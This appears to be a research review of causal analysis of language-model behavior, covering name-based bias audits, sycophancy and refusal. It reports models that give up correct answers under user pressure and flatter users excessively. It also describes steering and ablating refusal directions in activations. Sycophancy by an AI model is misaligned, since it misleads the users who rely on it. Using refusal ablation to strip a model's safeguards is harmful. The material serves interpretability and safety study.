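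Calling the effect of changing a name an effect of race requires further argument. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that many discrimination experiments manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself. Experiments alone can't determine what counts as a signal of race, because that depends partly on sociology and on what people consider discrimination to be. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else about the name. They studied people, and a model may respond differently to the same names.

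An auditor who defends the bundle must also use realistic bundles. Audits usually choose names that are strongly associated with one group, but many Black applicants have names that are also common among White people. To estimate how a model treats Black applicants in general, an auditor would have to use each name in proportion to how common it is among those applicants. A developer who wants to correct the model also needs to know which part of the bundle it responds to.

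A name is only one way a prompt can convey information about a person. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four: a name, an explicit label such as "Black male", an earlier conversation, and the use of African American Vernacular English. They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models on 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law.

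For each request, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without it. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, but at about 0.66 between different cues for the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32 percent of the time.

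Race, in the ordinary sense, is therefore too coarse a variable to have a single, well-defined effect on these models. The question "How does the model treat Black users?" has different answers for users who give their name and users who write in dialect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues for race and reporting the result for each.

### Young, gray hair and glasses

Researchers who want to divide an effect into parts must choose a vocabulary, the set of concepts they will use to explain the model. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) show how this choice changes the explanation. They studied a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. Their vocabulary included "young", "gray hair" and "glasses", and their causal model allowed age to affect gray hair and glasses. A second network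 redrew the photographs to match a change in any of these concepts.

They calculated how often each change would switch the classifier's label from "young" to "old". Adding gray hair did so 31.8 percent of the time, adding glasses 0.2 percent, and making the person old 97.2 percent. Making a person old changes features such as wrinkles and may also add gray hair or glasses.

In one photograph, the network redrew a young woman as old but gave her neither gray hair nor glasses, and the classifier still labeled her young. When the network added either one, the label changed to "old". According to the causal model, if she had been old, she would have had about a 12 percent chance of gray hair or glasses, so the total effect of age on her label is 0.12.

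If the vocabulary contains only "young", all of this counts as a direct effect of age. If it also contains "gray hair" and "glasses", all of it becomes indirect, and changing her age while holding those two fixed will have no effect. If the vocabulary covered every visible feature, age would have no direct effect in any photograph.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it stays the same in all three cases. But it still depends on the causal model. Their model reflects a collection of celebrity photographs and implies that about three quarters of people would never have gray hair. A model fitted to the general population would probably give this woman a higher total effect.

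Auditors who swap names in prompts face the same choice. If race is the only concept they include, the whole effect of a name looks like a direct effect of race. Adding perceived class, nationality and familiarity counts some of that effect as indirect, and with enough concepts the direct effect may vanish. A finding that race has no direct effect on a model's hiring decisions may therefore depend more on how many concepts the auditor included than on the model. Applicants with different names may still get different answers.

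### Wording and layout as causes

The wording and layout of a prompt can each affect a model's answer, because the model receives them in the same text as the name or the price. Experimenters usually treat wording and layout as noise, though early audits already suggested that they matter. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the effect of applicants' names on hiring decisions varied with the prompt template.

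Newer models are still sensitive to some of these features. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, those listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more.

Rewording the instructions, by contrast, had no detectable effect in their study. When both groups had the same applications, it changed the ratings of Black applicants relative to White ones by 0.01 points. An initial comparison had shown a drop of 0.32 points, but it used different applications for the two groups. They tried only two rewordings, and only for hiring, so other changes of wording might matter.

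Tonneau and colleagues found that the reading difficulty of a prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. Dialect lowered the measured difficulty, and earlier conversations raised it. For GPT-5.2, each additional school grade of difficulty was associated with a change of about $254 in the recommended salary, but of at most half a percentage point in the chance of a "yes" on health or legal questions. The researchers didn't vary reading difficulty separately, so it may be a proxy for other differences between the cues.

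OLMo 2, one of the smaller models, provides better evidence that wording itself matters. When asked to guess users' race, it never identified anyone as Black from their dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. An auditor could have called this a response to race, but the model may have responded only to grammar and vocabulary.

Controlling for wording is difficult because the control's own content can affect the model's decision. Morla and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reason step by step would change its decisions. They compared this instruction with another of almost the same length, in case the extra words alone had an effect. But the second instruction was to use only the information in the profile and to apply the criteria uniformly. This request for fairness might itself reduce the effect of a name. Several unrelated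 sentences, each of the same length, would make a better control, because they are unlikely to share another feature that affects the decision.

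## Whether sycophancy is one behavior or several

In the audits of names and prices, the cause was hard to define, but the effects were simple, such as a "yes" to an interview or a purchase. In studies of sycophancy, the effect is hard to define because "sycophancy" covers giving up a correct answer when the user objects, praising a dull essay, and taking the user's side in a quarrel. Researchers often report that a change to a model raised or lowered its sycophancy, which makes sense only if these behaviors rise and fall together.

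### How the category grew

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers to find out what "sycophancy" means in research on language models. Early experiments mostly tested whether a model agreed with a claim or opinion the user had stated. Later researchers widened the term to study personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. For example, ELEPHANT, a set of tests for "social sycophancy", measures whether a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of a problem.

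Ye and colleagues found that 44 of the papers covered openly agreeing with factual errors and 30 covered adopting the user's opinions. Only 12 covered praising the user's abilities, character or work, and one covered subtler deference, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94 percent of them considered sycophancy a significant problem, the experts disagreed about what it includes. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. Abandoning a correct answer under pressure received the highest average rating, while implicit deference to the user as a person averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

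Whether these behaviors belong together in a causal description depends on what happens to the others when something changes one of them, so a better survey would not settle the question.

### What a causal claim about sycophancy assumes

In the survey, 89 percent of the experts agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. In this stage, developers adjust a model toward the replies that people, or programs standing in for them, prefer. If the stage raises some kinds of sycophancy and lowers others, its effect on overall sycophancy depends on the mixture a researcher measures, just as the effect of a medium cholesterol level depended on the mixture of HDL and LDL.

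Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and a third averaged four of the ELEPHANT measures. The table shows the percentages before and after preference training.

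| Model | Abandons correct answers | Adopts opinions | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training made Tülu 3 better at standing by correct answers but also more likely to adopt the user's opinions. The unweighted average of its three scores rose by 0.2 points, which hides both changes. In OLMo 3 all three scores rose, so "preference training increased sycophancy" is true of that model however the scores are weighted.

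The contrast is larger over all of training. The first version of each model had only learned to continue text. From that version to the final one, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell in all three models while the other two scores rose. In SmolLM3, abandonment of correct answers fell from 66 to 43 percent and adoption of opinions rose from 71 to 92 percent. But the earliest versions often produce malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out, so the comparison between later stages is more reliable.

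Yang and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because most of it is already present after the previous stage, when models learn from example replies.

### Steering agreement and praise separately

Two behaviors might also change together in training only because the training data encouraged both. Intervening inside a trained model can show whether they have to change together. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tried this with agreement and praise in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*.

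Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. The researchers define three behaviors:

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a false claim (y = c, but c ≠ y*).
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a true claim (y = c = y*).
- Sycophantic praise: the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that answers "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

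Nine datasets of simple arithmetic, translations, comparisons and general facts independently varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise. They included only questions the model could answer when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance wouldn't be counted as sycophancy. The model had to give the correct answer in at least 80 percent of 50 attempts and assign it about 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer.

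For each behavior, they computed a direction from the difference in average activations and steered three models along it. They steered sycophantic agreement and praise upward and genuine agreement downward. The table shows the average change in the steered behavior across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other behaviors in parentheses.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
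|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because of the filter, the unsteered Qwen3-30B accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Suppose a single variable controlled how readily the model agrees with the user. Increasing it could only add agreement with false claims, because the model already accepted every true one, and decreasing it could only remove agreement with true claims. A single variable would therefore produce the same selective changes as two separate ones.

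A harder test, which used questions that invite common misconceptions and applied no filter, avoids this problem. Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8 percent of its replies and with a true one in 6.2 percent. Steering along the sycophantic direction moved agreement with false claims between 45.3 and 52.7 percent, but agreement with true claims only between 6.0 and 6.3 percent. Steering along the genuine direction moved agreement with true claims between 5.3 and 9.1 percent, but agreement with false claims only between 49.6 and 50.7 percent. The effects are small, but a single variable controlling both kinds of agreement would not produce them.

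The separation of praise from agreement does not depend on the filter in the same way. Agreement with false claims started near zero, so steering toward praise had room to raise it, but in the two Qwen models it hardly did. The measure of praise is open to doubt, however. Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves inserted the compliments into the replies, and measured the effect of steering by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are" and scoring the adjective. Unprompted flattery in a long conversation may work differently.

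### Double dissociation

Double dissociation is neuropsychologists' standard test for whether two abilities depend on separate processes. Suppose a brain injury leaves one patient unable to recognize faces but still able to read. The two abilities might depend on separate processes, or recognizing faces might just be harder and so fail first. If a second patient can recognize faces but can't read, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases.

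For a model, the test requires one intervention that changes the first behavior but not the second, and another that does the reverse. This follows the rule that one should be able to set each variable independently, applied here to behavioral categories. If two behaviors pass, a category that combines them mixes two variables. If they fail, the result is less conclusive, because a better intervention might still separate them.

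In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) applied this idea to two kinds of agreement. In factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's opinion.

The researchers had another model write 3,000 conversation openings of each kind, including the first reply. The user then objected with one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's not right", and the model under study wrote the next reply. GPT-5 labeled the results, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 88 percent of the labels. The final datasets had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each kind for each model.

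The researchers trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on both. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
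| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A probe for one kind of sycophancy works almost as well on the other in Gemma, but loses much of its accuracy in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds are also similar in Gemma but not in Llama, with cosine similarities of +0.84 and −0.11 respectively. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

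Probes and angles only show what the activations contain, so testing whether the behaviors can be changed independently requires steering. The next table gives the largest change in each behavior, in percentage points, as the researchers varied the strength of each direction.

| Direction | Gemma, factual | Gemma, opinion | Llama, factual | Llama, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
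| Opinion | 64 | 80 | 11 | 59 |

Gemma shows no dissociation, since each direction strongly changes both behaviors. Llama shows half of a double dissociation, since its opinion direction changes opinion sycophancy far more than factual sycophancy, but its factual direction changes both about equally. Baez and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the two kinds more distinctly. The probe results support this conclusion, but the evidence doesn't meet the stricter standard of double dissociation.

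They also tested whether the distinction helps reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one combined direction, the lowest rates they reached without spoiling too many replies were 11 percent for factual sycophancy and 14 percent for opinion sycophancy. With two directions of adjustable strength, the rates were 9 and 7 percent. Part of this modest gain may come from trying more settings, since the lowest of many noisy results tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. Running the same comparison on Gemma, where a second direction should add little, would show how large that part is.

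### One variable in Gemma, perhaps two in Llama

If these results hold up, "gives in to the user" is a reasonable single variable for Gemma but too coarse for Llama. A developer who reduces factual sycophancy by steering can expect opinion sycophancy to fall as well in Gemma, but would have to measure both in Llama.

The two kinds of sycophancy can behave as one variable even when one is more common than the other. Before the researchers balanced the datasets, Gemma gave in on 74 percent of the factual conversations and 26 percent of the opinion ones. For Llama, the figures were 34 and 44 percent. Gemma's two rates are further apart than Llama's, yet they move together more closely under steering. A researcher who compared only the initial rates would have wrongly guessed that Gemma, rather than Llama, needs two variables.

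The right grain for a behavioral category can therefore differ between models, even when the definition is the same. This is a problem for ranking models by a single sycophancy score, because the score may measure one tendency in one model and average two in another. Baez and colleagues tested only two models, which differ in size, developer and training, so nobody can yet say what makes the kinds of sycophancy form a single tendency.

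### Whether the directions come from the datasets

A skeptic could reply that the directions reflect the wording of the conversations the researchers wrote. Arguments about the course of the Nile use different words from arguments about modern art, and a probe may detect that difference.

Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length, the wording of the objection and several other features, but they warn that subtle differences probably remain and limit how precisely they can measure the model's representations. As a check, they trained a classifier on the words of the replies alone. Its AUC was 0.97 for factual and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. The probes did only slightly better, especially in Gemma, so phrasing may account for much of what they detect.

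Another control shows that being able to tell two kinds of example apart is weak evidence that they involve different behaviors. A probe distinguished factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly in both models, with an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00, yet in Gemma both kinds respond to the same steering.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed an earlier Gemma model to agree out of warmth, for approval, or to avoid conflict. A probe identified these three modes perfectly from the activations, which is unsurprising because the instructions differed. Probes still reached 97 percent accuracy when the researchers dropped the instructions and relied on the situation to produce each mode, though they acknowledge that the probes may be responding to the text of the situations. The modes also shared a dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to a mode changed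 the model's output by less than 7 percent of the maximum possible. The three modes could therefore share most of their mechanism even though a probe can tell them apart perfectly.

The angle between two directions can also follow from how researchers define the behaviors. Suppose a model's activations have one component, a, for whether the reply agrees with the user, and another at right angles to it, t, for whether the reply is true. If all combinations are equally common, genuine agreement lies along a + t and sycophantic agreement along a − t. Their cosine similarity is then

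(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²),

which is close to 1 if the truth component is small and 0 if the two components are equally long. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B and about 0.07 by layer 25. A model that registers agreement first and truth later would give the same result. In that case its own variables would be "agrees" and "true", and sycophantic agreement would be one combination of their values.

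The objection less easily explains the difference between Gemma and Llama. Both received the same kinds of conversation, so if topics alone made the directions differ, the directions should have differed in both models. But each model wrote its own final replies. If Gemma opens most of its concessions with the same apology, whether about a fact or an opinion, a probe that detects the apology would transfer between the two. Researchers could test whether wording explains the difference by having both models read identical replies and refitting the probes.

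### Evidence from behavior alone

Behavioral tests avoid the difficulties of interpreting directions, and they also suggest that sycophancy is a mixed category. Ye and colleagues report that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. Syco-bench's four tests measure siding with the user against a friend, shifting toward the user's position, favoring ideas attributed to the user, and going along with delusions. Scores on these tests correlate only weakly across models, at below 0.3 according to *PARROT* (2025). Syco-bench's creator notes that the tests may capture independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them may not measure it well.

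In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) counted praise as excessive if it went beyond what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warranted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3 percent of replies about chemistry. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the model's overall rate of excessive praise from 10.0 to 13.9 percent but slightly lowered its total rate of praise, so the same change can affect the two rates in opposite ways.

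Correlations across models are still indirect evidence, because models differ in many ways at once. A better test is to change one kind of sycophancy in a single model and measure the others. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported factual sycophancy in each of two small models, and set them to zero. Factual sycophancy fell, even for new questions and new kinds of pressure, and general abilities stayed largely intact. The change had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or social sycophancy.

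The altered models also became less willing to accept corrections from an expert, a textbook or a software tool, even when the correction was right. Nobody calls deferring to such sources sycophancy. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so the two mechanisms are related but not identical.

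Larger models show a similar link. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21 versus 78 percent of the time), but it also adopted suggestions from a source described as reliable less often (27 versus 98 percent), so the first gap may not be specific to sycophancy. Telling models to resist the user also reduced how often they adopted suggestions from such sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the leading models tested.

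For these models, factual sycophancy seems more closely related to accepting corrections than to flattery. Splitting "sycophancy" into smaller parts would not reveal this, because accepting corrections is not a form of sycophancy. An experimenter who measures only sycophancy could mistake a general increase in stubbornness for an improvement.

A more careful intervention can weaken some of these links. *FIGS* (2026) compares system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy but often made models withhold warranted emotional support. A prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy in all four models tested without increasing those failures of support. Switching Gemini 3.8 Flash from this second prompt to the factual one lowered sycophancy by another 17.5 points but raised failures of support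 by 40.9 points. The second prompt's designers had tuned it by hand on the same scoring rules, so the result shows only that it is possible to reduce sycophancy without increasing failures of support.

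## Whether a model refuses and how it refuses

A model that refuses a request can give different reasons, such as that the request is dangerous, that a computer program has no body, or that the question makes no sense. The causes that explain why it refused may be too coarse to explain why it gave one reason rather than another.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Researchers have since asked whether other kinds of refusal work the same way.

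### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) drew on four existing test sets for requests that a model should not simply carry out, and sorted them into 11 categories. Six categories involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that go beyond what a model can do. "Unsupported" requests need abilities it lacks, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person. Two more, "incomplete" and "indeterminate", cover requests that give too little information to answer. The last category comes from a test for mistaken refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

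For each category, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's average activations just before its reply to 32 requests in that category and to 32 harmless ones. This gave 11 directions in each of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. When they repeated the calculation in Gemma with other requests from the same category, the new direction was almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

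Directions for different categories were much further apart. Joad and colleagues describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but their figures for Gemma vary widely. Of the 55 pairs of categories, 18 fall in that range, 26 above it and 11 below it. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals are nearly at right angles, with a similarity of −0.06.

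The researchers then steered each model along each direction and gave it 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At a strength of 100, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of each kind, whichever direction they used. At a strength of 60, the direction for help with crimes still made Gemma refuse every harmless request, but the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse only 47 percent of them.

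Some directions need to be applied more strongly than others. To compare how they trade off refusing harmful requests against refusing harmless ones, one can set each direction's strength so that Gemma refuses about two thirds of harmless requests.

| Direction | Strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98 | 65 |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98 | 66 |
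| Mistaken refusals | 30 | 95 | 65 |
| Humanizing | 60 | 100 | 66 |
| Unsupported | 60 | 95 | 69 |

The trade-off is nearly the same for all five. However, Gemma already refused 89 to 97 percent of the harmful requests at a strength of only 10 across all 11 directions, so the directions had little room to differ. Steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests was one clear exception, as it left refusal rates unchanged at about 50 percent.

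### Different groupings for different effects

The directions differ more in how they affect the content of a refusal. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the humanizing direction, it replied that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing. It replied that it couldn't understand when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, and that the theft was illegal and immoral when steered along one of the safety directions.

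To measure this, Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction on 25 harmful requests and had another model classify the replies. The table shows the most common type of reply and its share of the 25.

| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
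| Indeterminate | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Help with crimes | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |

For each of the other six directions, safety was the most common reason in all three models.

The steering direction is a variable with 11 values. When steering is strong, all 11 have about the same effect on whether Gemma refuses. With a small tolerance, the causal partition puts them in one group, and only the steering strength is left to vary. If the effect is instead the reason Gemma gives, the 11 values form at least three groups. Three directions mostly produce claims of inability, one produces complaints that the request is unclear, and seven produce appeals to safety.

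"The experimenter steered Gemma toward refusal" is proportional to the fact that Gemma refused, but too general to explain why Gemma said it was only an AI. "The experimenter steered Gemma along the humanizing direction" is too specific to explain the refusal. In Yablo's terms, it is enough for a refusal but not required, because steering along any of the other directions would also have produced one.

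The grouping by stated reason differs between models, as the grouping of sycophantic behaviors did. The humanizing direction groups with the unsupported direction in Gemma but with the safety directions in Llama. The shares are rough, because with 25 replies a true share of 60 percent has a standard error of about 10 points. Even so, a drop from 100 to 40 percent is too large to be chance.

The single group for "refuses or not" also depends on what counts as a refusal. Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier that counted some requests for clarification as refusals. For example, when asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier labeled that reply a refusal. The three people who checked the labels disagreed with one another on roughly 11 percent of replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit refusals, implicit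 ones that the reader has to infer, and partial compliance. If an experimenter stopped counting clarifying questions as refusals, the direction for incomplete requests might no longer belong with the rest.

### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why such different directions have such similar effects on whether a model refuses. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active for refused requests than for harmless requests the model answered.

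The autoencoder had 16,384 features in each of the three Gemma layers examined. Any two categories shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features. The rest were more specific. In the last of the three layers, 106 features were in the top 1,000 only for incomplete requests, and 6 only for hate speech. Some of these more specific features were associated with a style, such as curt replies to the effect that the model doesn't understand, and others with a subject, such as legal disclaimers.

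On this account, each direction is a different mixture of features from a shared core, which makes the model refuse, and more specialized features, which shape what it says. Steering with ten of a category's top features also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The size of the core is less certain because Joad and colleagues compared most categories with the same pool of harmless requests. Any feature rare in that pool could rank highly on every list without having much to do with refusal.

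The shared features are also hard to name. GPT-4 labeled each feature from the requests that activated it most. It described one feature as being about messages meant to harm the public when given requests from all the test sets, but about unsupported media when given only requests that exceed the model's abilities. The feature may follow a distinction that has no ordinary name.

### Natural causes and controls that work

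Steering shows that a direction can make a model refuse, but not that the model's ordinary refusals come about that way. Similarly, a car stops if the driver brakes, stalls the engine or hits a wall, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone which of them stopped the car at a particular traffic light. Joad and colleagues don't present their interventions as proof of what normally causes a refusal.

Angles between directions can't settle the matter either. Suppose steering along v makes a model refuse, and u is at right angles to v and has no effect on the output. Steering along v + u then has the same effect as steering along v, although the cosine similarity of the two is

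|v| / √(|v|² + |u|²),

which is 0.5 if u is about 1.7 times as long as v. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many different directions have equivalent effects for this reason. If an experimenter rescales v + u to the length of v, only half of it points along v, so it needs twice the strength. This would fit the first table, where the humanizing and unsupported directions needed a strength of 60 and the others 30. But idle components can't be the only difference between the 11 directions, because the directions also change the reasons that models give.

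Testing which refusals depend on a given direction gives better evidence about natural causes. Joad and colleagues tested this by removing a direction they had derived from safety refusals. In Gemma, 34 to 45 percent of refusals persisted in the four categories that involve missing abilities or information, compared with at most 15 percent in any other category. So although steering along the safety direction can make the model refuse almost anything, many refusals unrelated to safety also depend on other components. The contrast is less clear in Llama, where 43 percent of refusals in one of the safety categories also persisted.

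The answer also depends on which requests researchers compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one request asks for information the model can't have, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for information it shouldn't reveal, such as a real person's private number. The other two are similar but answerable. In six models, the similarity between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

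*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also uses matched requests but reports much lower similarities in Qwen3-4B. The direction for harmful requests had a similarity of 0.19 with the direction for missing knowledge and 0.09 with the direction for ambiguous questions. Steering along the harmful-request direction still changed how often the model declined the other two kinds of request. Directions from matched requests also had larger effects than directions from unrelated collections of requests, so a low similarity may reflect the prompts as much as the model.

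Son and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier layers determine that it will refuse, and its last layers specify the grounds. The component common to both kinds of refusal favors words such as "sorry", while the difference between them in the final layer separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal". If they are right, the distinction between "whether" and "how" reflects different stages of the model's computation, not just an experimenter's way of sorting replies.

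Their probe results complicate this account. A probe trained on safety refusals identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This gap was already present in the early layers, so the two kinds of refusal differ well before the stage at which the model is supposed to specify its grounds for refusing.

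### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that whether a model refuses a request does not always match whether it judges the request harmful. A refusal therefore does not necessarily mean that the model judged the request harmful.

Researchers collected harmful and harmless requests, including harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They examined the model's activations at two points in the prompt. At the last word of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. At the end of the full prompt, after the markers that chat software adds, the activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

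Zhao and colleagues used these clusters to compute one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions have different effects.

They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Steering toward harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because a push toward refusing would not produce that answer.

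The second result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the judgment of harmfulness. "No" is also a natural word for refusing, so if steering makes such words more likely, it could hide a change in the judgment. An example in Zhao and colleagues' slides suggests that steering does have this effect. For a plainly harmful request, steering toward refusal changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which would ordinarily mean that the request was harmless. The researchers conclude that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal directly. Rewording the question so that "No" meant harmful would help to test this.

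*HARC* (2026) found a similar structure in five families of models, though the angle between the two directions varied from layer to layer.

"The model refused" and "the model judged this harmful" should be separate variables, because a judgment of harm is only one possible cause of a refusal. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 20 percent of harmless questions about medicines. The first judges those questions harmful. The second judges them harmless but has learned to decline anything that mentions a dose. Training on harmless medical questions labeled "harmless" might fix the first chatbot but have no effect on the second. An experimenter who recorded only refusals could not tell the two chatbots apart, and an experimenter who treated every refusal as a judgment of harm would be wrong about the second.

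### Whether harmfulness divides by type

"Judged harmful" might itself be too coarse, since requests can be harmful in very different ways. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested this with 11 types of harm in three models. They computed a direction v for each type from pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, and a general direction g, scaled to length 1, from pairs of all types. They then took the part of v at right angles to g:

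v − (v · g)g.

If harmfulness were a single variable, steering along this remainder should not make harmless requests seem harmful. To test this, Park and colleagues asked each model Zhao's question about possible harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Four others had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The 11 types ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

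One general variable may thus be adequate for some types of harm but not for others. However, the remainder for adult content may partly represent the topic. One pair contrasts a harmful request for a pornographic screenplay with a harmless one for a romantic drama, so the difference between them includes sexual content as well as harmfulness. Adding sexual content to a harmless request might make a model call it harmful even if the model has only one general notion of harm.

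A remainder can also work through general harmfulness. Each remainder was at right angles to the general harmfulness direction at the layer where the researchers added it, but most of them moved the activations toward general harmfulness in later layers. The model may first represent several types of harm separately and then combine them into a single judgment.

The ranking of types was less consistent between models for refusals, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and harassment raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 percent of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgments by 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1 percent. This suggests a double dissociation between judging and refusing, but 7.1 percent of about 100 requests is only about seven refusals.

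Probes can also tell types of harm apart, but that is weaker evidence. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a probe to recognize ten types, and it reached an average AUC of 0.90 even at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The probe could have been picking up vocabulary. In an exploratory study of Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace found that probes for harmful requests scored above 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. After they reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8.

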